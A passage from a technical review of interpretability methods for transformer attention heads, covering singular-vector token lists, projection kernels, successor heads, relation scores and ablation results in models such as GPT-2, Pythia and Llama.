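A control run on matrices of random Gaussian numbers produced no meaningful lists, so readers were probably not just finding themes in arbitrary tokens. The control does not show that singular vectors are more interpretable than other directions in the same head. If nearly everything a head writes concerns the law, a random mixture of its write directions could also produce a list of legal words. Testing this would require random directions drawn from the head's own output subspace.

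### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

Millidge and Black report that about 70–80% of the top singular vectors in later layers are highly interpretable. They based this figure on counts from MLP matrices, labelling 40 directions in the input matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLPs (960 in all) in about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme.

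Millidge and Black then automated the labelling by using GPT-3 to propose a theme for each list and, with a second prompt, to check the proposal. They applied this to the first 30 directions of the MLP input and output matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and again about 70–80% passed. The share rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. They warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, and that the check only partly corrected this.

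The two counts also differ on which directions are interpretable. In the hand count, the first direction and the later ones were interpretable least often, while GPT-3's success rate hardly changed with rank. GPT-3's prompt may explain part of this difference. One of its worked examples was a list of very common words and punctuation marks, with "most of these words are prepositions" as the correct answer. GPT-3 could therefore assign a theme to a frequency vector that a person would reject as uninterpretable.

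Millidge and Black's evidence about OV matrices consists of examples and general impressions, including that the token lists often start to deteriorate around the 30th direction. They did not label 50 directions in every OV matrix of GPT-2 medium, which would have meant 19,200 lists and, by their estimate, about 100 hours of work.

### How well defined are the directions?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that when two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique, because rotating the two read directions and the two write directions together gives the same matrix. If the values are close but not equal, a small change to the weights can rotate the vectors by a large angle.

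For example, suppose a head copies a "fire" direction with strength 5.1 and an orthogonal "ice" direction with strength 4.9. In these two coordinates, its matrix has 5.1 and 4.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing both zeros to 0.1 turns the singular vectors by 22.5 degrees, so each becomes a noticeable mixture of fire and ice. If the strengths were 8 and 2, the same change would turn them by only about one degree.

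Millidge and Black agreed with the principle but doubted that it explained their results. Their original graph ran past the 64th singular value, where the values drop almost to zero, and this made the first 64 look nearly equal. In a new plot, these values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and they did not think any were close enough to their neighbours to cause a problem.

This answers the objection only in part. If 64 values fall steadily by a factor of 20, each is only about 5% smaller than the one before, so further training or a different treatment of layer normalisation might still mix neighbouring directions. But mixing unrelated subjects would produce jumbled lists, so the coherent lists in L22H3 suggest that its top directions are not badly mixed. Heads with one broad theme provide weaker evidence, because mixing two legal topics, for example, would still produce a list of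 legal terms.

A second limitation is that a head of size 64 has at most 64 singular vectors on each side, all at right angles to one another. Models probably represent many more features than they have dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Suppose a head writes one direction for lawsuits and another for prisons, 60 degrees apart, in response to two unrelated inputs of equal strength. Its first write vector points along the average of the two directions, with singular value 1.22, and its second points along their difference, with singular value 0.71. Projected onto the vocabulary, the first would look like "law" in general, and the second would have lawsuits at one end and prisons at the other.

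Some of the broad themes and opposed pairs in real heads could arise in this way, even if the model does not use either direction as a unit. Millidge and Black accepted that singular vectors cannot recover every feature, but thought the vectors might capture a reasonable share of them, or useful averages of similar features. They were also trying sparse coding, which fits a larger set of directions and represents each vector as a combination of only a few of them.

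The method also works poorly on early layers. Millidge and Black could interpret few singular vectors before about layer 5 of GPT-2 medium. The ones they could interpret often concerned adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers or word fragments. They suggest that early layers deal with syntax and broad associations, and they give a similar reason for their lack of success with QK matrices. Another possibility is that early heads write in directions that match no token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats this mismatch as the main limitation of vocabulary projection. An early head may therefore have a clear function even if its token lists look meaningless.

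Even when a singular vector's top tokens form a coherent list, they may capture only a small part of its direction. Millidge and Black converted a singular vector's top tokens back into a residual-stream vector, and the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original. If the conversion lost nothing, the tokens would account for about a quarter of the original vector's squared length.

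### Comparing whole subspaces

A group of singular vectors can have a well-defined span even when the individual vectors are unstable, if a clear gap separates their singular values from the rest. An OV matrix has such a gap after the 64th singular value, so the set of all directions a head can write is much more stable than any one singular vector in it.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compare these whole subspaces with a measure called the projection kernel. Let Q and Q′ each have 64 columns of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span the two subspaces. The kernel is

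PK = ‖QᵀQ′‖_F² = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

where the θs are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest available at right angles to those already chosen. If two subspaces share exactly ten directions and are otherwise at right angles, PK is 10. For random subspaces of GPT-2 small's dimensions, the formula in Yamagiwa and colleagues' paper gives an average of about 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.1.

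Yamagiwa and colleagues wanted the kernel to replace the composition score, in which a few directions with large singular values can dominate. Because the kernel ignores singular values and does not depend on the choice of basis for each subspace, it also avoids the instability of individual vectors that Wentworth objected to.

They also produced token lists for whole subspaces. For each token, they centred and normalised its unembedding vector, projected it onto the subspace that the head writes to, and measured the length of the result. In GPT-2 small, the top tokens of L10H6 include many political words, those of L9H4 are personal pronouns, and those of L8H5 are punctuation such as "?" and "!". Heads in early layers were again hard to interpret.

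These lists are more stable than those of single vectors, but they contain less information. A length has no sign, so the list for L10H6 does not show whether the head promotes or suppresses political words, or what input would make the head write them. Yamagiwa and colleagues tried to check the lists by collecting the tokens that each head promoted on ordinary web text, but the results were not meaningful. They suggest that most contexts were unrelated to a given head's top tokens, and that carefully designed inputs might work better.

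The kernel did better at finding relationships between heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by how much the earlier head's output overlaps with the later head's input, and checked whether the ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles in the IOI task. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for a random ranking. The kernel scored 0.446 for outputs that feed queries and 0.451 for outputs that feed keys, compared with 0.227 and 0.352 for the composition score. For outputs that feed values, it scored only 0.289, while two other similarity measures exceeded 0.4.

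L4H7, a head with no established role in the task, also stood out in the rankings, which were computed from the weights alone. Its value input overlaps with the outputs of many earlier heads, and its output overlaps with the inputs of many later ones. Yamagiwa and colleagues had to run the model on text to find that L4H7 attends mainly to the current position.

### Do single directions do separate work?

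Removing a singular direction is one way to test whether the model uses it as a separate part of its computation, which a coherent token list does not show. Millidge and Black removed directions by subtracting σ_k u_k v_kᵀ from the OV matrix, which leaves every other singular direction unchanged.

Millidge and Black removed the "fire" direction from L22H3 and gave GPT-2 medium a prompt for which "fire" was the obvious next word. The log-probability of "fire" fell much more than when they removed other directions from the same head. Removing the "ice" direction raised it. These results fit the token lists well, but they concern one head and one word. Millidge and Black also found that removing one direction was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour, apparently because other layers have similar effects.

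Ahmad and colleagues tested many directions at once in GPT-2 small. They decomposed every head's QK and OV matrices and both matrices of every MLP, with the biases included, and gave each singular direction a mask m_k between 0 and 1. With column vectors, the masked OV output is

Σ_k σ_k [m_k v_kᵀx + (1 − m_k) v_kᵀx′] u_k

where x is the head's attention-weighted input on the real prompt and x′ comes from a similar prompt with a different answer. A direction with m_k = 1 works normally, and one with m_k = 0 carries only irrelevant information. Ahmad and colleagues then adjusted the masks to minimise the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the masks. The model's own weights stayed fixed.

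The experiments used indirect object identification (IOI) and two other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the gender-pronoun task, it continues sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she".

| Task | Directions pruned | KL divergence | Accuracy, pruned / full model | Exact match |
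|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 33% |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

The gender-pronoun result is the most convincing, since accuracy hardly changed when only 3% of the directions were kept. The greater-than result is much weaker. Exact match, which appears to measure how often the pruned model's top token matches the full model's, was only 33%. Some of the pruning also has little to do with structure inside heads, because a task does not need every head. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit contains only 26 of the 144 heads. But Ahmad and colleagues also report that most of the heads that were used relied strongly on only a few directions.

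Their most detailed example is L9H6, one of the name movers. The directions they describe belong to its QK matrix, so they affect which tokens the head attends to. One responds almost entirely to the first token of the text. Another separates names, which average +3.52, from verbs such as "went" and "gave", which average −4.44. A third responds to names in general, often more strongly to their first mention. This shows that name-moving involves several distinct patterns of attention, but it does not separate L9H6's output into components.

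The best evidence for OV matrices comes from the pronoun task. Projected onto the vocabulary, the second write direction of L9H7 gives "his", "he" and "himself", and the first of L10H9 gives "her", "she" and "herself". Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly the attended input activated these and other directions. For L10H9's first direction, the average activation was −0.273 on prompts about men and +0.652 on prompts about women. They then replaced each direction's activation with its average from prompts about the other gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream, in some runs after multiplying it by a constant.

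| Multiplier | Logit difference on "he" prompts | "he" predictions switched to "she" | Logit difference on "she" prompts | "she" predictions switched to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The logit difference is the correct pronoun's logit minus the other's. *Beyond Components* describes the control over pronouns as perfect, which is true only after amplification. The row with a multiplier of 1 best shows how much the model normally relies on these directions. They seem to account for most of its preference for "he" on prompts about men, but a smaller share of its preference for "she" on prompts about women. With a large enough multiplier, almost any vector that favours "she" over "he" would reverse the prediction. The intervention also bypasses all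 later layers, so it measures only the direct effect on the logits.

The same experiment includes a misleading token list. The first singular vector of L11H7 has the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "hers", and its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of the other gender directions. From the weights, it looks like the most important gender direction. But its average activation was 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so it contributed almost nothing to the choice between them, and the learned mask removed it. The singular value measures how strongly a head responds to a direction if the input contains it, not how much the input varies along that direction.

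The first two write directions of L10H9 both have "her", "she" and "herself" among their top tokens, even though the directions are orthogonal in the residual stream. Two directions can favour the same few tokens but differ in their effect on the other 50,000. Similar token lists therefore do not show that two directions have the same function, and the decomposition does not guarantee that each direction has a different subject.

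We don't yet know whether singular vectors are the right way to divide a head. Ahmad and colleagues found that their selected directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection. But they kept the singular vectors fixed throughout, so a different set of perpendicular directions within the same heads might do as well or better. They acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular vectors as separate functions.

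### Can the small singular values be ignored?

Most analyses of this kind look only at the top few singular vectors. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) tested what the rest contribute. They sorted the singular values of each weight matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured the damage to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

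Removing the largest tenth of the singular values always substantially increased the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. In the query, key and value matrices, smaller singular values also mattered, but progressively less. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive, and only a few of their singular values had much effect. In the MLPs, however, the smallest tenth mattered more than some of the middle tenths.

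The effect was larger after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues trained BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and removed singular values from all its matrices except the embedding. Removing the smallest tenth before this training made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing the same tenth afterwards reduced it sharply. Fine-tuning apparently made the model depend on these weak directions, so an analyst who inspects only the largest singular values and their vectors could miss part of what fine-tuning changed.

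These results apply only indirectly to individual heads. Staats and colleagues decomposed the value and output matrices of whole layers, which combine all the heads, rather than the product W_O W_V for each head. The most surprising results also came from MLPs or from removing directions from all types of matrix at once.

Ahmad and colleagues provide more direct evidence about OV matrices. In the pronoun task, the learned masks fully kept the 31st direction of L6H3, whose top tokens are forms of "they" and "them". They also mostly kept the 24th direction of L11H8, whose top tokens include "their" and "they". An analyst who stopped at the tenth direction would have missed both. It is therefore reasonable to start with the directions that have the largest singular values, but a small singular value is a poor reason to discard a direction.

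### Naming directions without a vocabulary list

Two studies from 2026 replace the list of top tokens with other descriptions. *From Weights to Concepts* studies the image encoder of OpenCLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. The encoder has no vocabulary to project onto, so the method maps each head's write directions into the shared space and describes them with phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts.

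Choosing the phrases closest to a direction gave coherent descriptions that captured little of the direction, and adding more phrases hardly helped. This is consistent with the loss that Millidge and Black saw when they converted token lists back into vectors. A standard algorithm that builds the direction from several phrases reconstructed it much better, but often chose unrelated phrases. The method in *From Weights to Concepts* adds a reward for phrases that resemble those already chosen, and falls between the other two in both coherence and reconstruction. In the last four of the model's 24 layers, it found directions for red things, winter scenes, Californian beaches and things that come in pairs.

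An editing experiment tested whether the descriptions were useful. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against the wrong backgrounds, such as land birds over water, which causes errors in a classifier that relies on the background. A language model selected the directions whose descriptions concerned backgrounds, and the researchers set their singular values to zero.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
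|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing the same number of random directions did slight harm, so the descriptions clearly identified something relevant. But removing whole heads, using labels that an earlier method had assigned by running the model on images, achieved most of the gain. Splitting the heads into directions added only 2.6 points on the worst group. Other edits had smaller effects. Rescaling directions to suit three classification tasks raised accuracy by at most one point, and suppressing directions linked to unsafe content improved retrieval with unsafe queries by 0.2 points for text and 1.5 for images.

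Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, describe directions by the text that activates them. They took the top three read directions of every OV matrix in Llama 3.2-1B, and the top three pairs from every QK matrix. A language model described what each direction responds to. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted which other passages would activate the direction. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. Random predictions scored 0.143.

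Some descriptions scored very well. In L11H25, one OV read direction responds to Christmas and related holidays (0.93) and another to pumpkin spice and Halloween (0.96). The approach can also succeed in early layers, since it does not depend on a direction resembling an output token. In L2H11, an OV read direction for the start, effective date or duration of events scored 1.00. However, the approach requires running the model on text, which the analysis of weights was meant to avoid.

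Many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may have more abstract functions than a literal description of the text can capture. They also warn that a high score does not prove a direction is meaningful, because automated interpretation can produce plausible explanations even for random directions. They treat singular vectors as features that a head responds to, as does *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), which they cite. In their causal test, they deleted one QK pair in L11H25, which weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to an earlier holiday word. This supports their interpretation of where the head attends, but does not test the OV descriptions.

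## How can heads that map one token to another be recognised?

A token-mapping head attends to one token and promotes a different, related one, such as "Paris" for "France" or "Tuesday" for "Monday". Eigenvalues compare what a matrix writes with what it reads, so they are poorly suited to a head whose output should differ from its input. The more successful methods check particular entries of the full OV circuit, so researchers must decide beforehand which token pairs to look for.

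### The days of the week

In a vocabulary of seven tokens, the days of the week, a head might add 1 to the logit of the day after the one it attends to. Applying its table seven times brings every day back to itself, so each eigenvalue λ satisfies λ⁷ = 1. The eigenvalues are the seven seventh roots of unity, which are 1 and three complex pairs at ±51, ±103 and ±154 degrees from the positive real axis. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero, so the copying score is 0. The singular values are all 1 because the table only reorders the entries of a vector, which preserves its length.

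Centring the unembedding subtracts 1/7 from every entry. This changes the eigenvalue 1 to 0 and leaves the other six unchanged. Those six sum to −1 and their absolute values sum to 6, so the score becomes −1/6, which an analyst might mistake for weak suppression.

Suppose the head also adds 0.5 to the logit of the attended day. Every eigenvalue increases by 0.5, so the eigenvalues sum to 3.5 and their absolute values sum to 7.45. The score is 0.47, or 0.34 after centring. The largest entry in every column still belongs to the next day, as it does whenever the amount added to the attended day's logit is below 1. As that amount approaches 1, the score approaches 0.78.

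A mapping head can get a high score even without a separate copying term. For example, if the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, a head can read a day's two coordinates, rotate them by a seventh of a turn and write the result. The next day always gets the largest logit, but the days on either side of it, including the attended day, get smaller positive logits. The score is cos 51.4°, or 0.62. With 100 numbers around the circle, the rotation is only 3.6° and the score is 0.998, although the head never ranks the attended number first.

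| Head | Copying score | Score after centring | Nonzero singular values after centring | Days whose top output is the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next day | 0 | −0.17 | six, all 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Next day plus half a copy | 0.47 | 0.34 | six, from 0.59 to 1.37 | 7 of 7 |
| Rotation around a circle | 0.62 | 0.62 | two, both 3.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Previous day | 0 | −0.17 | six, all 1 | 0 of 7 |

The first and last heads do opposite things but have the same eigenvalues and singular values. All four matrices are normal, so non-normality does not cause this.

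As in the chain of 64 tokens described earlier, one weak link can change every eigenvalue. *Determinants of modular Collatz graphs and variants*, a 2026 mathematics paper, uses the general rule that every eigenvalue λ of a cycle with ℓ links of different strengths satisfies λ^ℓ = P, where P is the product of the strengths. If the head handles six days perfectly but does nothing when it attends to Sunday, P is zero, and so are all seven eigenvalues before centring.

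The angles of the eigenvalues carry some information, but the copying score mostly discards it by keeping only their cosines. In Kundu's experiment with small character-level models, Claude treated first-layer heads that work on position as rotations and read the distance between positions from the eigenvalue angles. This should be harder for a mapping between words, because a head's eigenvalues reflect everything the head does. A ring of seven eigenvalues for the days of the week would be visible only if the days had a separate part of the matrix.

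### What one singular pair can express

Singular vectors are more useful than eigenvectors for recognising these heads because each pair has separate read and write directions. If the top tokens for the read direction are countries and those for the write direction are capitals, this suggests that the head maps countries to capitals.

One pair can connect two groups of tokens without showing which member of one goes with which member of the other. Consider a head that sends four countries to their capitals through three equally strong pairs:

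| Pair | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | France and Spain, against Japan and China | Paris and Madrid, against Tokyo and Beijing |
| 2 | France and Japan, against Spain and China | Paris and Tokyo, against Madrid and Beijing |
| 3 | France and China, against Spain and Japan | Paris and Beijing, against Madrid and Tokyo |

If every effect has size 1, attending to "France" adds 3 to "Paris" and subtracts 1 from each of the other capitals. The first pair alone would raise "Paris" and "Madrid" equally. A head that mapped "France" to "Madrid" and "Spain" to "Paris" could have the same first pair.

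The individual mapping is in the sum over all the pairs. For an attended token s with embedding e_s, the effect on the logit of token t is

M_ts = Σ_k σ_k (W_U u_k)_t (v_kᵀ e_s)

An analyst who examines the singular-vector pairs separately has to add up their effects mentally. This is especially hard for the next-day head, because its singular values are all equal and so its singular vectors are not unique. One valid pair reads mainly Sunday, Monday and Tuesday and writes mainly Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, which looks more like copying than like mapping each day to the next.

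Labelling the read and write directions is another source of error. *From Weights to Concepts* gives the example of a direction for "a red apple", which a search for the closest concept might label either "red" or "apple". If the read direction is mislabelled in this way, the mapping will have the wrong input.

### Successor heads

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested directly for heads that map an item in an ordered sequence to the next item, using the full OV circuit with the effective embedding. Their dataset has eight kinds of sequence: numerals from 1 to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and days and months in full and abbreviated form. Only the day and month sequences wrap around, so that Monday follows Sunday and January follows December.

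A head passes the test for a token if, in that token's column, the successor's entry is larger than the entry of any other token in the same sequence. The succession score is the share of tokens for which the head passes, and a head that scores above one half is called a successor head.

To pass this test, a head must promote the successor more than the attended token itself, so a head that mainly copies fails. But it has to promote "Tuesday" more than only the other days, so it could pass while promoting thousands of unrelated words even more. Numerals also make up about two-thirds of the basic list, before variants with and without a leading space are added, so a head could pass mostly on numerals.

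Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, although GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0's score is eight times the next highest, so the test clearly singles it out. The Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters also did well on Roman numerals, which were not in the dataset, but the original Llama-7B did poorly.

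Gould and colleagues tested whether the effective embedding already contains the successor, in which case the head would contribute little. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, they used a trained decoder to predict the next token from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. The decoder predicted the successor less than 1% of the time. It tended to complete common phrases instead, such as "first time" and "Sunday morning".

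One head of limited rank can handle 200 numerals, and part of the reason seems to be that it works largely on their last digits. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors into a few active features, on the effective embeddings. They found ten features that each respond to numerals with the same last digit. Passing the feature for 2 through L12H0 promotes numerals ending in 3. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the embedding of "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head's top ordinal became "eighth".

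Such edits, when they raised the digit, worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Edits that lowered the digit often failed, because the head favours items after the successor over items before it. The features did not explain days or letters at all. Like a singular pair, a last-digit feature therefore captures only part of the mapping.

Gould and colleagues then examined L12H0 on 128 passages from the Pile, a large text dataset. Succession accounted for 38% of the loss reduction from the head's direct effect. The head also helped predict acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" when the next token was an abbreviation ending in "D", a function that the succession score does not detect. But on each of 64 prompts that required the next number or letter in a list, L12H0 contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

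The direct path accounts for less of the computation in GPT-2 small. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* identifies L9H1 as that model's successor head. Removing it from the circuit reduced performance by 28% to 43%, depending on the type of sequence. Removing the MLP in the same layer, which runs after the head, reduced it by more than 90%. The paper concludes that this MLP, which the full OV circuit leaves out, is mainly responsible for finding the next item.

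### MAPS and the relation score

Elhelo and Geva generalised this kind of test to many relations. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), starts from a list D_R of token pairs (s, t) that express a relation R, such as ("France", "Paris"). In column-vector notation, the relation score of a head with table M is

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs in D_R for which t is among the k largest entries in column s of M) / (number of pairs in D_R)

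They test for suppression by using −M in place of M. They apply the first MLP to the embeddings for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, which gave better results without it.

For GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and two Pythia models, k is 10, or 1 for the two copying relations. For Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, it is 25, or 3 for copying, because their vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more variants of each word. A head counts as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. Pythia's vocabulary has only 32 country-capital pairs in which both names are single tokens, so a head can reach that threshold with five correct capitals.

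The 20 relations fall into four categories:

- Algorithmic relations include copying, a word's first letter and the following year.
- Knowledge relations include a country's capital, a country's language and a product's maker.
- Linguistic relations include past tenses, antonyms and pronouns.
- Translation covers English to French and English to Spanish.

The number of heads that met the threshold varied widely by relation. GPT-2 xl had 60 for capitals and 71 for copying names. For homophones, Llama-3.1 70B had two and the other five models had none. The best head in Pythia 12B scored 1.00 for the following year and 0.97 for capitals.

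As a control, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV matrices with random ones whose entries had the same average and spread as those in the same layer. In five models, none of the random matrices met the threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads. A head is therefore very unlikely to meet the threshold by chance.

The control was also meant to rule out high scores that arise only because related tokens have similar embeddings, but it is less convincing there. A random matrix destroys any similarity between "France" and "Paris", whereas a head that simply copied "France" would preserve it and might put "Paris" in the top ten as a side effect. Likewise, a head that copies "1958" may well raise the score of "1959". Elhelo and Geva found that many of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium also met the threshold for capitals, languages and following years. Some of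 these extra functions may be real, but the identity matrix would have been a useful second control. The succession test avoids this problem by requiring the successor to score higher than the original token.

### Do relation scores predict behaviour?

Elhelo and Geva ran each model on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's actual output at the last position had "London" among its top k tokens. They then correlated each head's resulting score with its score from the weights. They did this once with the head's attention confined to the last token and once with its normal attention.

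When attention is confined to the token, both scores use the same OV matrix, so their correlation mainly tests whether the first-MLP embedding approximates the head's input well. With normal attention, the correlation also depends on whether the head attends to the token.

In a second experiment, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of prompts that required the relation. The results for Llama-3.1 8B include both successes and failures:

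| Relation | Correlation, attention confined | Correlation, normal attention | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 | 30 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
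| Noun to pronoun | 0.89 | 0.79 | 35 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| English to Spanish | 0.82 | 0.81 | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Product by company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 12 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | – | – | – | – |

Some of the weak correlations are for relations that hardly any head implements. For example, the best head for matching products to companies scored only 0.18. Attention matters more in other models. For name copying in Pythia 12B, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.57 when heads attended normally. Using words that span several tokens usually didn't weaken the correlation much. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, it was higher than for single tokens or at most 0.05 lower.

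The removal experiment tests the ranking of heads more than it tests the 15% threshold, because Elhelo and Geva removed every head with a score above zero, up to 150 heads, or 250 for the 70B model. For capitals in Llama-3.1 8B, they removed 19 heads, though only five met the threshold. For name copying, they removed 70, of which only three met it.

The clearest result was in Pythia 12B, where removing 75 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 0.97 to zero, while removing 75 random heads left it at 0.95. Removing the selected heads did not reduce accuracy on two unrelated tasks, so they were not important for every task. Removal was less selective for first letters in Llama-3.1 8B, where average accuracy on unrelated tasks also dropped, from 0.96 to 0.67.

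A head can implement a relation that the model does not depend on. For pronouns in Llama-3.1 8B, the weights predicted the heads' outputs well, but removing 35 heads had no effect on the task. The model presumably has another way to choose the pronoun.

### Recovering known heads

MAPS also passed a test on heads that other researchers had found by intervention. In GPT-2 small, it classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. This is a modest test, because Wang and colleagues had already confirmed those five heads with a very similar score. MAPS found 21 other name-copying heads, six of which were known backups. It missed one backup name mover and one backup negative head.

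The heads outside the known circuit could be false positives or heads that the model did not use for the original task. Elhelo and Geva compared these heads' relation scores with their outputs when the heads attended only to a name, and found a correlation of 0.94. The heads therefore seem to copy names when they attend to them, though how often they do so depends on the prompt, as with L8H11.

The method also recovered the heads that Merullo and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 medium for naming capitals, and found 15 more. This is better evidence about token mapping because the relation connects two different words.

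### Finding a mapping without guessing it

A relation score shows clearly whether a head implements a given relation, but only if someone thought to test for it. A list of 20 relations would probably not have included the acronym pattern in L12H0. Analysts can examine singular vectors without such a list, but they must then work out what connects the inputs to the outputs.

Elhelo and Geva also tried a method between the two. For each token, they measured how much the head amplifies its embedding:

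amplification of token t = ‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖

They took the 30 tokens with the largest values, listed the five outputs the head promotes most for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. This keeps each input next to its own outputs, unlike the two lists from a singular pair. In Pythia 6.9B, L16H11 maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". L15H3 maps historical names to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to "1943".

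GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 xl. Human judges checked a sample of heads and agreed with GPT-4o on 80% of them about whether there was a pattern. In most of the other cases, GPT-4o described a pattern that the judges could not see, so the 62% is probably somewhat too high. The method also covers only the 30 tokens that a head amplifies most, so it could miss a second function that the head has on other tokens.

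All these tests examine one head at a time, so they could miss a mapping that several heads share. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports a hint of such sharing among heads that attend to the previous token. Their OV matrices seem to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones, though the effect is very weak.

One could test a group of heads by adding their OV matrices and testing the sum. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) adds the OV matrices of Llama-2-7b's concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of an earlier word instead of its exact spelling, and uses the sum to extract a word's meaning from the residual stream. If the heads are in the same layer and all attend fully to the same position, the sum gives their exact combined output, apart from biases. If they are in different layers, the sum only approximates it,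 because each layer receives a different version of the stream.

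## What do the eigenvalues and singular values of QK matrices reveal?

A QK matrix scores a pair of positions as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Both vectors come from the same residual stream, so the matrix is square and has eigenvalues. These give some indication of whether a head attends to positions that resemble the query position. They can't describe copying as an OV matrix's eigenvalues do, because a QK matrix produces a score and not an output vector that can be compared with the input.

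### Matching and direction

Suppose v is a unit eigenvector of W_QK with a real eigenvalue λ, so that vᵀ W_QK v = λ. If two positions both contain v, the head adds λ to the score between them. If one contains v and the other −v, it subtracts λ. A positive eigenvalue therefore suggests that the head attends from a position to others that resemble it, and a negative one that it attends to others that differ.

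This reading is looser than it looks, because a head can treat a pair of positions differently depending on which of them is looking. Any square matrix W is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

S = (W + Wᵀ)/2 and A = (W − Wᵀ)/2

The symmetric part, S, gives a pair of tokens the same score in both directions, while the antisymmetric part, A, gives them scores of opposite sign. If a head gives "France" a score of 1 when looking from "of", and gives "of" a score of 0 when looking from "France", then S contributes 0.5 in both directions, and A contributes 0.5 in the first and −0.5 in the second. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), which edits the two parts separately in models that handle images and text, includes a proof that their squared Frobenius norms add up to that of the whole matrix. In this example each part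 accounts for half of the squared norm, so even a one-way preference is half symmetric by this measure.

The antisymmetric part adds nothing to the score between a vector and a copy of itself. Whether a head attends to exact copies therefore depends only on S, whose eigenvalues can differ from those of W. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, so the ratio used for the copying score would be 1. But the score between the vector (1, −1) and a copy of itself is −2. The eigenvalues of S are 3 and −1, and the negative one, which makes such negative scores possible, lowers the ratio to 0.5. Both pairs of eigenvalues add up to 2 because W and S have the same diagonal.

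QK eigenvalues also depend more on arbitrary choices than OV eigenvalues do. Ignoring layer normalisation, one could double one coordinate of the residual stream and adjust every matrix to compensate, without changing the model's behaviour. This would preserve the eigenvalues of W_OV but generally change those of W_QK. On the QK side, only the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of S would be certain to stay the same.

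Training seems to affect the balance between the two parts. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) introduces a symmetry score, which is positive when the symmetric part dominates and negative when the antisymmetric part does. Encoder-only models such as BERT, where every position can attend to every other, had more symmetric QK matrices than decoder-only models such as GPT-2, where positions attend only backwards. The decoders scored higher on a separate measure of directionality, which concerns a few dominant columns in the matrix. These differences are plausible because either of two words can help predict the other in an encoder, while only the earlier word can help in a decoder. The comparison uses one matrix for each layer and the median across layers, so it describes types of model and provides little information about any single head.

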